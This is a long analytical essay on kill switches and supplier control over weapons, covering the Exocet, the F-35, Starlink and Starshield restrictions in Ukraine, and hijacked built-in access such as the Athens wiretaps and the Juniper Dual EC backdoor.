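A reader named John Schilling pointed out that a satellite-navigation jammer costs a couple of hundred dollars. If a Stinger can't fire without a position fix, the Syrian government can disable the rebels' missiles by jamming the area. If it can fire without one, a terrorist in New Jersey can use a jammer to unlock a stolen missile. Schilling also asked what would power the clock in a missile that may sit switched off in a bunker for twenty years. A small long-life battery could do it, but when it died the missile would either lock or lose its expiry date.

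Several readers expected captors to bypass any switch, since they would have the weapon and plenty of time. Zittrain accepted, in an interview for Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, that no safeguard is foolproof against someone who has the equipment. He thought it more useful to consider how much time and effort a captor would need to defeat the lock. That depends heavily on the weapon. A mechanic could probably rewire a Humvee in an afternoon. One of Schneier's readers thought a switch made sense only in a weapon that needs a huge amount of software to operate, such as the F-35 fighter.

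Another reader was sure that an enemy would eventually learn to forge the disabling command by bribing or blackmailing someone or hacking a contractor. Zittrain's expiry date largely solves this problem. A weapon that accepts only renewals has no stop command to forge, so a hacker who breaks the renewal code can at most keep it working longer. An enemy who can't forge a renewal might still jam the signal until the weapon's permission expires.

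Buyers might refuse a weapon that its maker could switch off. Zittrain replied that buyers may already wonder whether their weapons contain secret switches, and that they would at least know the terms of an announced one.

The US military has already given up one control that hindered its own forces. It used to deliberately degrade the civilian satellite-navigation signal to deny other users its full accuracy. One reader recalled that military receivers were so scarce during the 1991 Gulf War that many American soldiers carried civilian ones, and the military turned the degradation off until the war ended.

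### When a switch is worth having

One of the more patient commenters argued that nobody can judge kill switches in the abstract, because the answer depends on the costs and benefits of a particular design. An army could set up the comparison like this. A switch is worth having if

(chance of capture × chance the switch works × harm avoided) > (chance of false denial × its harm) + (chance an enemy triggers it × its harm)

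In an illustrative case, an army has 100 tanks, and one unit of harm is one of its tanks failing in battle. Each tank has a 10 per cent chance of capture during a war, the switch disables half of the captured tanks, and a captured tank that still works does 4 units of harm. The benefit of the switch is 0.10 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 units per tank, or 20 for the fleet.

If the switch wrongly disables 5 per cent of the tanks, the army loses 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 units per tank, or 5 for the fleet. If each tank has its own key, and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of triggering the switch in any given tank, the army loses another 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units per tank on average, or 1 for the fleet. The benefit of 20 is much larger than the total loss of 6, so the army should want the switch.

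Now suppose that all 100 tanks share one key, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of getting it. Each tank is as likely to fail as before, so the expected harm would still be 1 unit if losing 100 tanks at once were 100 times as bad as losing one. But an army can work around one disabled tank, while losing all 100 on the morning of an attack could mean losing a city. If that does 2,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units. Adding the 5 units for false denials gives 25, which exceeds the benefit of 20, so the army should refuse the switch.

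The break-even point is a 0.75 per cent chance that the enemy gets the key. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 0.75 per cent from 1 per cent, so the army would do better to give each tank its own key than to refine the estimate. The 1 per cent estimate is probably too low for a shared key, because an enemy will try much harder to get a key that stops a hundred tanks than one that stops a single tank.

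The same numbers can be used to test Zittrain's worry about arms transfers. Without a switch, captured tanks would do 40 units of harm. A switch that works half the time cuts this to 20, but if the supplier feels safe enough to send 200 tanks instead of 100, the harm goes back up to 40.

If the supplier controls the kill switch, buyers also have to consider the chance that the supplier will use it against them. They would lose the whole fleet at once in that case too. The supplier may count that loss as a benefit, so the two sides can disagree about the value of a switch even if they agree on every estimate.

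### The Exocet codes

On test ranges, safety officers can remotely destroy a missile that goes off course. It is less clear whether any exporter has hidden a remote kill switch in a conventional weapon. *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (De Luce, 2011) reported that specialists knew of no evidence that any country used remote switches outside nuclear weapons. They thought a switch would be costly and complicated, and that few manufacturers would want to build a weak point into their own product.

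The best-known claim to the contrary concerns the Exocet, a French anti-ship missile that Argentina fired at British ships during the Falklands War of 1982. On 4 May an Exocet hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield and killed 20 of the crew. According to the psychoanalyst Ali Magoudi, the French president François Mitterrand told him in a session three days later that Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had threatened to use nuclear weapons against Argentina unless he gave her the "secret codes that render deaf and blind the missiles", and that he had given in.

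In *The Sphinx and the curious case of the Iron Lady's H-bomb*, Follain (2005) accepts that Mitterrand handed over the codes. But Magoudi could confirm only what Mitterrand said, not whether it was true. The retired admirals who had run the Royal Navy also denied that anyone had considered a nuclear attack.

Follain also gives a better-supported account. Investigations in the 1990s found that France had given Britain a lot of technical help, the most valuable of which concerned the Exocet's homing radar. "Deaf and blind" may have meant only this. An Exocet uses radar to find its target ship in the last stretch of its flight, and a navy that knows how the radar works can jam it or lure the missile towards a decoy. In that case, France would have given away the missile's secrets, and no kill switch would have been needed.

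British officials suspected that the French Exocet missile had a kill switch. France denied it, but the officials came to disbelieve the denial, partly because of what they found in an earlier version of the missile that Britain had bought, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Proto Thema's *France urged to come clean on Exocet kill switches* (2022). Lord West, who commanded a frigate in the Falklands War and later headed the navy, had heard of the alleged switch but understood that Britain had been refused the technology. In 2022 two senior Conservative MPs, Tobias Ellwood and Liam Fox, called on France to explain, according to MercoPress' *Falklands War* (2022).

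The rest of the war makes it hard to believe that Britain had working codes. Exocets killed 46 British sailors, 26 of them after the Sheffield attack, when the missiles hit two more ships on 25 May and 12 June. The British government also kept worrying that Argentina would get more of them. In *Falklands*, a message released in 2013, Thatcher warned Mitterrand of a "devastating effect" on relations if it became known that France was supplying Exocets to Peru, which might pass them on. The Independent's *Margaret Thatcher warned François Mitterrand off selling Exocets to Argentina* reports that her attorney general sketched a scheme to have a secret agent hijack a planeload of the missiles. Neither step makes much sense if Britain could already switch the missiles off.

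Meanwhile, French technicians were helping to keep the Exocets working. MercoPress (2012) describes a French team, mostly employees of a company 51 per cent owned by the French state, that stayed in Argentina throughout the war despite Mitterrand's embargo. Its leader said three missile launchers had failed a test and his team had located the fault. If France had brought the technicians home, Argentina might have gone to war with three fewer launchers.

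### Grounding an F-35 without a switch

Support of this kind is central to the dispute over the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin. Sixteen armed services fly more than 1,100 of them, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). After the United States abruptly paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers across Europe began to ask whether Washington could also disable its allies' jets. Fortune's *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) describes the fear of a hypothetical switch buried in the aircraft's millions of lines of code.

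Belgium's chief of defence saw no indication that the F-35 could be disabled remotely, and the Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block its jets by interfering with the electronics from outside. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme stated, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin pointed journalists to the Belgian and Swiss statements.

No public evidence contradicts these denials, but buyers cannot confirm them because they do not control the software and much of the hardware arrives sealed. The better reason to believe them is that Washington would gain little from a secret switch. The United States can already ground the jets by other means, and an enemy who found the switch could disable a whole fleet.

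TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes how the jets depend on files that the crew loads before a mission. The files describe, among other things, the enemy's radars and air defences. The aircraft's computers use them to identify what the sensors pick up and to plot the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect the jet. Specialists in the United States program and test these files for most foreign customers. The customers pay the full cost, but American policy forbids them to run their own tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory and received a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman.

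If the United States stopped supplying the files, the old ones would get less accurate every time an enemy moved or modified a radar. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, said in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) that the jets could still fly without software updates but would be "much more likely to be shot down".

Spare parts would run out too. Many of the jet's electronic boxes are sealed because of export controls, and customers have to send them to approved facilities for repair. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. A buyer could keep some jets flying for a while by using up its stocks and taking parts from other jets. Even with full support, only 44 per cent of the US fleet could perform at least one of its missions in 2025, and 25 per cent could perform all of them, according to GAO figures in Berliner Zeitung's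 *Streit um 88 F-35* (2026).

In the broad sense, a kill switch includes withholding something a weapon needs, and the denials do not cover that. The programme office said it was committed to giving all users full support under existing agreements, but a government can break such a commitment. TWZ also considered whether a hacker or the United States itself could harm a fleet through the computer network that carries the files and orders the parts. Several countries have paid for firewalls to protect their own data on that network.

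This slow kind of switch can't stop a defecting pilot from flying one sortie, but it is very effective against a government that captures an F-35 and wants to operate it, because nobody will send that government parts or mission files. A rightful buyer would also lose its fighter force over months if an ally stopped sending them.

Israel negotiated terms that free its F-35 fleet from most of this dependence on the United States. It can operate its jets outside the American network, install its own software and carry out its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs spare parts from abroad. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argued that a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions has bigger problems than access to F-35 mission files.

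### "Jailbreaking" the jet

The F-35 is the only fighter the Netherlands flies. In February 2026 its state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said on a Dutch podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," a remark he said he should never make. Jailbreaking a device means removing its maker's restrictions so that it can run software the maker has not approved.

Tuinman gave no details, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) said outsiders could not verify the claim. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, acknowledged that Tuinman might have been speaking figuratively. Even if Dutch engineers could install their own software, they would still need parts from the American supply chain and someone to write the mission files. Trevithick thought jailbreaking could prompt Washington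 to cut off those parts, if it had not already. Tuinman also said that an F-35 without further updates would still be better than other fighters, which is easier to defend.

Jailbreaking an F-35 would be tampering by the aircraft's rightful owner. The protections that stop a captor from altering the software would also have to stop the Dutch air force. If Tuinman was right that his engineers could get past them, a capable enemy with a captured jet might also be able to.

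### What buyers have done since

Canada had planned to buy 88 F-35s, but Prime Minister Mark Carney put the order under review in March 2025, during a trade war with the United States and after President Trump talked of annexing Canada. Trump had also mused about selling allies jets with limited capabilities. The review was due to end in 2025, according to CityNews' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026), but it was still open when the first two aircraft arrived at an Arizona training base in October 2026. Ottawa has committed money for at least 16.

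Canada's alternative is Sweden's Gripen. El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026) describes one option with 30 F-35s and 60 Gripens and another with 72 and 40. Either mix would need two supply chains and two training systems, and Canada would still depend on Washington because the Gripen's engine is subject to American export controls. In November the Pentagon published a paper warning that buying Gripens would worsen the Canadian forces' shortage of personnel.

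Switzerland, which had insisted that nobody could block its jets, cut its F-35 order from 36 to 30. Dagens PS's *Sårbara kassakistor* attributes the cut to rising prices, since the Swiss discovered that the price they had agreed to was not fixed, as they had thought.

Turkey has felt the supplier's power most directly. The United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying the Russian S-400 air-defence system, and did not deliver aircraft Turkey had already paid for. *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey’s F-35 Jet Transfer* (Manuel, 2026) reports that six were still in American storage in October 2026. Proto Thema's *Το παζλ των ρωσικών S-400 και των αμερικανικών F-35 για την Τουρκία* reports that Trump has since said Turkey agreed to give up the S-400, though Congress still has a say in any transfer.

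It is hard to tell how much the fear of a kill switch has affected sales. The New York Sun's *Fearing American ‘Kill Switches,’ European Militaries Are Buying Local* reports that allies are turning away from American arms after Washington cut and then restored Ukraine's access to the Starshield satellite network. National Security Journal argues that the United States has almost always supported the weapons it sold to allies, and that the kill-switch story helps European governments justify spending on their own arms industries. Both accounts could be right. Canada's quarrel with Washington and Switzerland's bill would have given both countries reason to reconsider even without talk of a switch.

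### Autonomous weapons and their suppliers

Canada's review also covers autonomous aircraft that would fly alongside its fighters. These aircraft could depend on their supplier even more than the F-35 does. An F-35 pilot with outdated mission files can still notice that something looks wrong and turn back, but an autonomous aircraft relies entirely on its software. If the supplier stops sending updates while the enemy changes its radars and camouflage, the aircraft will make more mistakes, with no pilot on board to notice them.

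A buyer could avoid depending on the supplier by retraining the neural networks itself, which for small vision networks takes a few graphics cards and some days. It would need readable model weights and a mission computer that accepts its software. Encrypted weights and signed updates protect the aircraft from a captor, but if only the supplier has the keys, they also prevent the buyer from reading the weights or installing its own software. A buyer should therefore ask for a set of keys before signing the contract, while it can still go to another supplier.

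Cheap attack drones differ because they consist mostly of commercial parts that a buyer can replace without the supplier's help. A supplier that wanted to keep control over them would have to add an explicit switch, such as Zittrain's expiry date. If it objected to the buyer's war, it could then let the permissions lapse on drones in the warehouse, but it could not call back one already flying without a radio.

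## Starlink in Ukraine and the supplier's power to disconnect

A supplier has much more control over a drone that needs the supplier's network all the way to the target than over one that needs only permission at launch. Many Ukrainian drones and command posts need a continuous connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. This gives SpaceX a kill switch for any weapon that cannot work without Starlink, although Musk calls it a civilian commercial service. SpaceX has cut off service to Russian soldiers and, according to Reuters, to Ukrainian ones too.

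### How the network decides whom to connect

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about the size of a pizza box that exchanges data with satellites. SpaceX sent Ukraine the first batch, and donors including Poland, the United States and Germany sent more. By April 2025 Ukraine had received over 50,000, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025).

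Starlink terminals need no local phone masts, and Russian forces have found them hard to jam or eavesdrop on. Command posts use them to watch drone video, and artillery crews use them to aim. Crews of explosive sea drones use them to steer the drones and to classify targets from the drones' video, as a researcher explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). Most short-range attack drones don't use Starlink because an ordinary radio link reaches about 15 km. Drones that fly 50 to 200 km behind Russian lines need a longer-range link, which in 2026 has usually been a satellite terminal.

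SpaceX can refuse a connection because of which terminal is asking, where it is, or how fast it is moving. Each terminal has its own identifying number and belongs to a user account. The satellites serve the ground in hexagonal cells, so the network has to know which cell a terminal is in, and the company can switch a cell off. It can also disconnect a terminal that moves too fast. Since February 2026 a terminal in Ukraine has stayed connected only if

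(its cell is open) and (it is on the approved list) and (it is moving slowly or its account is exempt from the speed limit)

Someone who captures a terminal can't remove these checks by modifying it, as he might remove a tank's expiry date, because they depend partly on SpaceX's network, which he can't access. His best option is to pose as a legitimate customer.

### The shutdown over Kherson

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, a southern region that Russia had occupied. Three people who knew of the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the cells went dark on the company's internal map. One source dated this to 30 September, while the others remembered only that it was around then.

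During the shutdown, surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. The offensive continued, and Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The shutdown probably happened, since the accounts from inside the company fit those of people who lost their connection near the front. The motive is less certain, but the three sources believed Musk feared a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons.

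In the better-known Crimea case, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had disabled coverage there to stop a Ukrainian sea drone attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to switch it on, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. The drones would have been useless either way, but their crews can plan around an area that has never had coverage, whereas the troops near Beryslav discovered mid-operation that they had none.

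In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps, which she didn't describe, to prevent it.

### An outage with no attacker

People who lost their connection during the Kherson shutdown could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or something else. A technical fault caused the worldwide Starlink outage of 24 July 2025, which lasted about two and a half hours. NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025) quotes a SpaceX vice president who blamed "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network".

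Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down across the entire front. According to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications*, he later reported that crews had flown combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another commander postponed several missions, Polskie Radio reports.

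This was a huge false denial, and it happened without an enemy stealing a key or forging a command. Spare terminals did not help because they all depended on the same software. A buyer assessing a supplier's kill switch should therefore consider the risk of the supplier's own mistakes as well as hackers and changes of policy. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, called the reliance on cloud services a "huge risk" and wanted local networks that keep working without the internet.

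### Smuggled terminals on Russian drones

US sanctions forbid the sale of Starlink to Russia, but in 2024 reports emerged that Russian soldiers in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that middlemen had brought in through third countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At first the soldiers used them to access the internet and relay video. By the end of 2025 they had mounted some on drones that could hit targets up to 80 km behind the front line.

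By January 2026, Russia was also fitting Starlink terminals to the BM-35, an attack drone with a range of up to 500 km, according to Ukrainian News. The terminal let an operator steer the drone in real time, whereas an ordinary Shahed flies to coordinates set before launch. The satellite link also let drones get past Ukrainian units that jam satellite navigation and ordinary radio.

The network could not distinguish these terminals from any other customer's. SpaceX could not simply switch off the cells, because the two armies were operating close together (Eurocom, *Блокада на Starlink за Русия*, 2026). Ukraine had also asked for coverage in part of the occupied territory. The company needed a way to tell a Ukrainian terminal from a Russian one a few kilometres away.

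### The approved list

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the solution at the start of February 2026. Ukraine would draw up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX would block all others in the country. Military communications officers entered their terminals' numbers in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. According to *Countering russian drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, civilians had to go to a government office with an identity document and a taxpayer number. Anyone with several terminals had to bring them all. The ministry refused to offer civilians online registration, citing security. It presumably feared that Russia would recruit Ukrainians as front men, as it had already done with people elsewhere.

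SpaceX also set a speed limit for terminals in Ukraine, which now reboot if they travel faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). The limit supplements the list of approved terminals, because a Russian who got a terminal approved under a false name still couldn't steer a fast drone with it for long. At 180 km/h, a drone covers 6 km in two minutes.

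The block took effect on 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, said the Russians faced a catastrophe and their command and control had collapsed. He had an interest in saying so, so the Russian reactions are better evidence. Boris Rozhin, a pro-Kremlin blogger, admitted there were "no alternatives at all, right now", although another Russian military blog said the radios still worked. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) quotes both.

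Ukrainian officers closer to the fighting were more cautious than Beskrestnov. In The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one said assaults had slowed, while the chief of staff of the Azov Corps said he had noticed no change. A drone operator thought the block would "only buy us a few weeks". OSW, a Polish research institute, found that Russian forces had to fall back on older means of communication for several days. The block clearly disrupted Russian communications and made Starlink far less useful for steering attack drones, but the evidence that it stopped infantry attacks is weak.

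It also cut off some Ukrainians. Tetiana Chornovol, a combat officer, wrote that two of her positions lost communication until her unit brought in another system. Beskrestnov said the problem affected soldiers who had not submitted their privately owned terminals. According to the ministry's *How to complete Starlink verification*, most users had registered in time, and a late registration took up to 48 hours.

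The ministry offered no way to check whether a terminal was on the list, so a unit could find out only by switching the terminal on. It also declined to say who administers the list or whether SpaceX can see it. Its caution makes sense, because the list is a new target. An intruder could add entries to give Russian terminals access or delete entries to cut off Ukrainian units. Even a stolen copy would give Russia a useful inventory of the terminals that Ukraine's army uses.

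### The speed limit that nobody admits to

The February rules left Ukraine's own fast drones dependent on an exemption. These drones use Starshield, a military version of the service that runs over the same satellites. Ukraine gets it through the US government under a German-funded contract that runs until April 2027, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The network identifies military users by their special accounts and lifts the speed limit for them.

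On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals across Ukraine began losing their connection at speeds ranging from 72 to 161 km/h. Nobody had warned the Ukrainians, and Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that a number of missions failed. By the next day, terminals stayed connected up to about 160 km/h. The limit ended on 24 October but returned around 10 November. Two Ukrainian military sources said in The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* that by the end of November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that restrictions were still in force.

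Many of the affected drones normally fly at about twice the limit. A 100 km flight takes 19 minutes at 320 km/h and 38 minutes at 160 km/h, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot. Drone pilots told The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint as *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, that they now needed more drones to hit the same target. One described "a gradual loss of efficiency". The journalist Stefan Korshak, quoted by TechRadar, thought the October limit had shut down the campaign against Russian supply lines almost at once.

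The limit is a bigger problem for interceptors, the drones that Ukraine uses to ram incoming Shaheds. Ukrainian sources say that terminals must work at 450 km/h or more to intercept the jet-powered version, and a drone limited to 160 km/h cannot catch one from behind. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the restrictions had idled 2,000 interceptors of one type, according to UA.News' *Sybiga poinformował o ograniczeniu prędkości sieci Starlink na Ukrainie*.

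Nobody has accepted responsibility. Two US officials and a Western one told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. A senior US official said the president had never made such a request. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that decisions on speed belong to Musk. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order after speaking with members of the administration. SpaceX told Ukraine that it had imposed no restrictions and that the problem was technical. A technical fault might explain the erratic first night in October, but it would be strange for one to follow the border of occupied territory.

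The October limit came as Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian oil refineries. The limit could not have stopped those strikes directly, because neither Starlink nor Starshield works over Russia and Ukraine steers its drones there by other means. If it was meant as pressure, it worked by hurting Ukraine elsewhere, through lost interceptors and supply trucks left unharmed. Kyiv also has to negotiate a new contract before the current one expires, and a senior diplomat said Ukraine was urgently seeking talks, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026).

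### Looking for another network

Both armies are trying to end their dependence on Starlink. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, but TechRadar reports that it has been losing satellites faster than it can build them. Ukrainian crews sometimes use mobile-phone networks, or drones that relay radio signals to one another. Mobile networks are easier to jam and cover only some areas, while relay drones need expensive equipment and often delay the video.

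Some Ukrainian teams have turned to HiSKY, an Israeli satellite provider that also works inside Russia. The system needs specialists on hand during a mission, so it suits a rare attack on a bridge better than daily flights. Switching a whole fleet would be slow, since many drones would have to go back to the manufacturer. One Ukrainian company has instead built a drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, just under the limit, which works only as long as whoever sets the limit doesn't lower it.

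### Drones with no link to cut

SpaceX's conditions restrict a drone only while it needs the Starlink connection. A mid-range drone may use the connection to navigate, find a target and get the operator's approval for the attack. Onboard software can take over these jobs one at a time, and each job it takes over reduces the supplier's control of the drone.

Suppose the drone on the 100 km flight can navigate by camera. It flies the first 95 km at 320 km/h without a connection, then slows to 160 km/h for the last 5 km so that the operator can see the video and approve the attack. The flight takes about 20 minutes, so the speed limit adds one minute instead of 19. This assumes that the terminal reconnects promptly, which Ukrainian crews say they cannot count on. Cutting the connection altogether would still stop the attack, because nobody could approve it.

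Disconnection works on weapons that keep a person in charge during the flight, but has no effect on a drone whose software flies it and chooses the target. Like jamming, it therefore pushes designers towards drones without a radio, such as the one that hit Zaporizhzhia. A supplier that cuts off an ally to restrain it gives that ally a reason to build drones that nobody can call back.

Autonomy doesn't completely free an army from its supplier. A commander still wants video to see whether a strike worked, and crews need a network to receive new terrain images and updated targeting software. Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian maker of interceptors, says the speed limit has not affected its ground-launched interceptors, because their terminals stay still. A complete shutdown would affect them. Musk wrote in October 2026 that the Ukrainian front line would "immediately collapse" without Starlink, according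 to UNN's *Musk said that Ukraine violated the rules for using Starlink*. The front line held through the outage of July 2025, but that lasted only two and a half hours, late at night, and Russia had no warning of it.

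## Built-in access that outsiders took over

In some systems, outsiders have taken over access that a maker built in for itself or for the police. Starshield is different, because Ukraine objects to how SpaceX and Washington use their control over it, but nobody has stolen that control from them. The best-documented takeovers involve telephone exchanges and office firewalls, and researchers have found a similar opening in a chip sold for military use. None of these is an autonomous weapon, but weapons depend on the same kinds of parts.

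### The wiretaps on Greek ministers

Police in most countries can tap a phone with a warrant, so makers of telephone exchanges include a function that copies a call to another line. In the exchanges that the Swedish company Ericsson sold in the early 2000s, this function came with an optional program in which the phone company's staff entered each warrant, as Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007). An auditor could compare the taps running in the exchange with the warrants in the program, and a tap without a matching warrant was probably illegal.

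An upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone Greece's exchanges the ability to copy calls, but the company had not bought the program that records whose phones should be tapped. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software in three of the exchanges. Whenever one of about 100 chosen phones made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to one of 14 mobile phones that the intruders had registered. The intruders' targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, and an employee of the US embassy.

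The intruders were very skilled. They altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of software in the exchange, kept their list of numbers in a part of memory that the rest of the system did not track, and apparently removed their own programs from the list of running software. Engineers later reconstructed about 6,500 lines of their code.

In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in a routine snapshot of the exchange's memory. Vodafone's chief executive had the software deleted at once. That warned the intruders, who could switch off their phones before the police located them. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account two years later, nobody had established who was responsible.

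The built-in function saved the intruders from writing the code that copies calls, though it did not make the break-in easy. The case matters for weapons because makers often ship the same software to every customer and charge extra to switch features on. A buyer that declines a remote-disabling option for its drones may still receive the code for it, without the logs that would show someone using it.

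### Salt Typhoon

American phone companies must also be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 US investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

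This last point leaves open whether the hackers ran wiretaps of their own or only read the records of official ones. Even the records would be valuable to China, because a list of tapped numbers would show which of its agents the FBI had identified.

Officials gave more detail in a briefing in December 2024. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that most people whose call records the hackers took were thought to be in the Washington area, and that the hackers listened to calls and sought text messages in a limited number of cases. According to The Record, the targets included officials from both presidential campaigns, and the hackers probably still had access. Fortune (2024) reported that the officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, beyond the targets of surveillance orders. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt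 Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* later reported that more than 80 countries were affected.

Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against built-in access than the Greek case, because phone companies keep call records for billing, and hackers who get deep into a network can steal them whether or not it has a wiretap system. Officials advised the companies to use more encryption. If callers' phones encrypted conversations end to end, neither intruders nor police could listen in through the exchange.

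### A changed lock in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls, which businesses and the US government used to encrypt traffic between their networks. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes what researchers found when they took the software apart to learn what the code did.

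Encryption relies on keys that nobody can guess, so each firewall contains a random-number generator. In 2008 Juniper adopted one called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. It holds a secret number s and uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical structure called an elliptic curve. In each round it outputs s × Q and replaces s with s × P. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible.

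Suppose someone knows the number d for which P = d × Q. He can multiply an output by d to get the generator's next secret:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

He can then work out every number the generator will produce from that point on, including the keys that protect the traffic.

Suppose the values were ordinary numbers, with s = 4, Q = 5 and P = 15, so that d = 3. The output is 4 × 5 = 20 and the next secret is 4 × 15 = 60. An eavesdropper who sees the 20 and knows d can calculate the secret as 20 × 3 = 60. Anyone could find d here by dividing 15 by 5, but on the curve, only someone who chose P and Q to be related in this way is likely to know it. In 2013 a New York Times article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to have this weakness.

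In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. In the example, suppose the new Q is 3. The output becomes 4 × 3 = 12, while the next secret is still 60. The intruder chose this Q so that his own d, 5, recovers the secret, since 12 × 5 = 60. Anyone who held the old d, 3, now gets 12 × 3 = 36, which is not the secret.

Apart from Q, the intruder had to change only the expected answer in the generator's self-test. The firewalls kept encrypting, and their output looked as random as before, so no test of the output could have revealed the change. Juniper distributed the altered software for about three years. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by installing their own Q on a firewall they had bought and decrypting connections they had recorded.

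Juniper's firewall was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an eavesdropper needs. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran, and the laboratory that certified the product missed the error. The same 2008 release lengthened a random value that each firewall sends openly at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs at least 26. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes, and the researchers consider them more consequential than the break-in of 2012. Juniper's first repair, in 2015, only restored the original Q. The company never explained how it had chosen that Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone held a key to it too.

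The NSA calls access that only it can use NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Debates about such access usually focus on whether officials can keep the key secret. At Juniper the key's secrecy made no difference, because the intruder changed the code to work with a different key. This took much smaller changes than adding secret access to a product that had none, so a reviewer was less likely to notice them.

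The same trick would threaten drones that obey signed commands, because an intruder in the manufacturer's source code could replace the public key on every drone at the next update. But if headquarters signs a new permission every day, crews will notice the next morning, when drones with the wrong key reject it. Juniper's firewalls ran without using the replaced key, so the change disrupted nothing. The keys most at risk on a drone are therefore the ones its owner rarely uses, such as the manufacturer's key for emergency repairs. An army could protect itself by regularly testing that those keys still work.

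### The test port on a military chip

Intruders had to change the software in Athens and at Juniper, but the opening in the ProASIC3 was in the silicon. Customers configure this chip with their own circuit designs after buying it. Its American maker, Actel, which Microsemi later acquired, advertised the chip's security and insisted that nobody could read a customer's design back out of it.

In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported finding undocumented commands in the port that engineers use to test the chip. A secret 128-bit key unlocked the commands. The researchers extracted it in about a day by measuring tiny variations in the chip's power consumption, and estimated that ordinary equipment would have needed some 2,000 years. With the key, they could read out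 the customer's design, reprogram the chip or destroy it.

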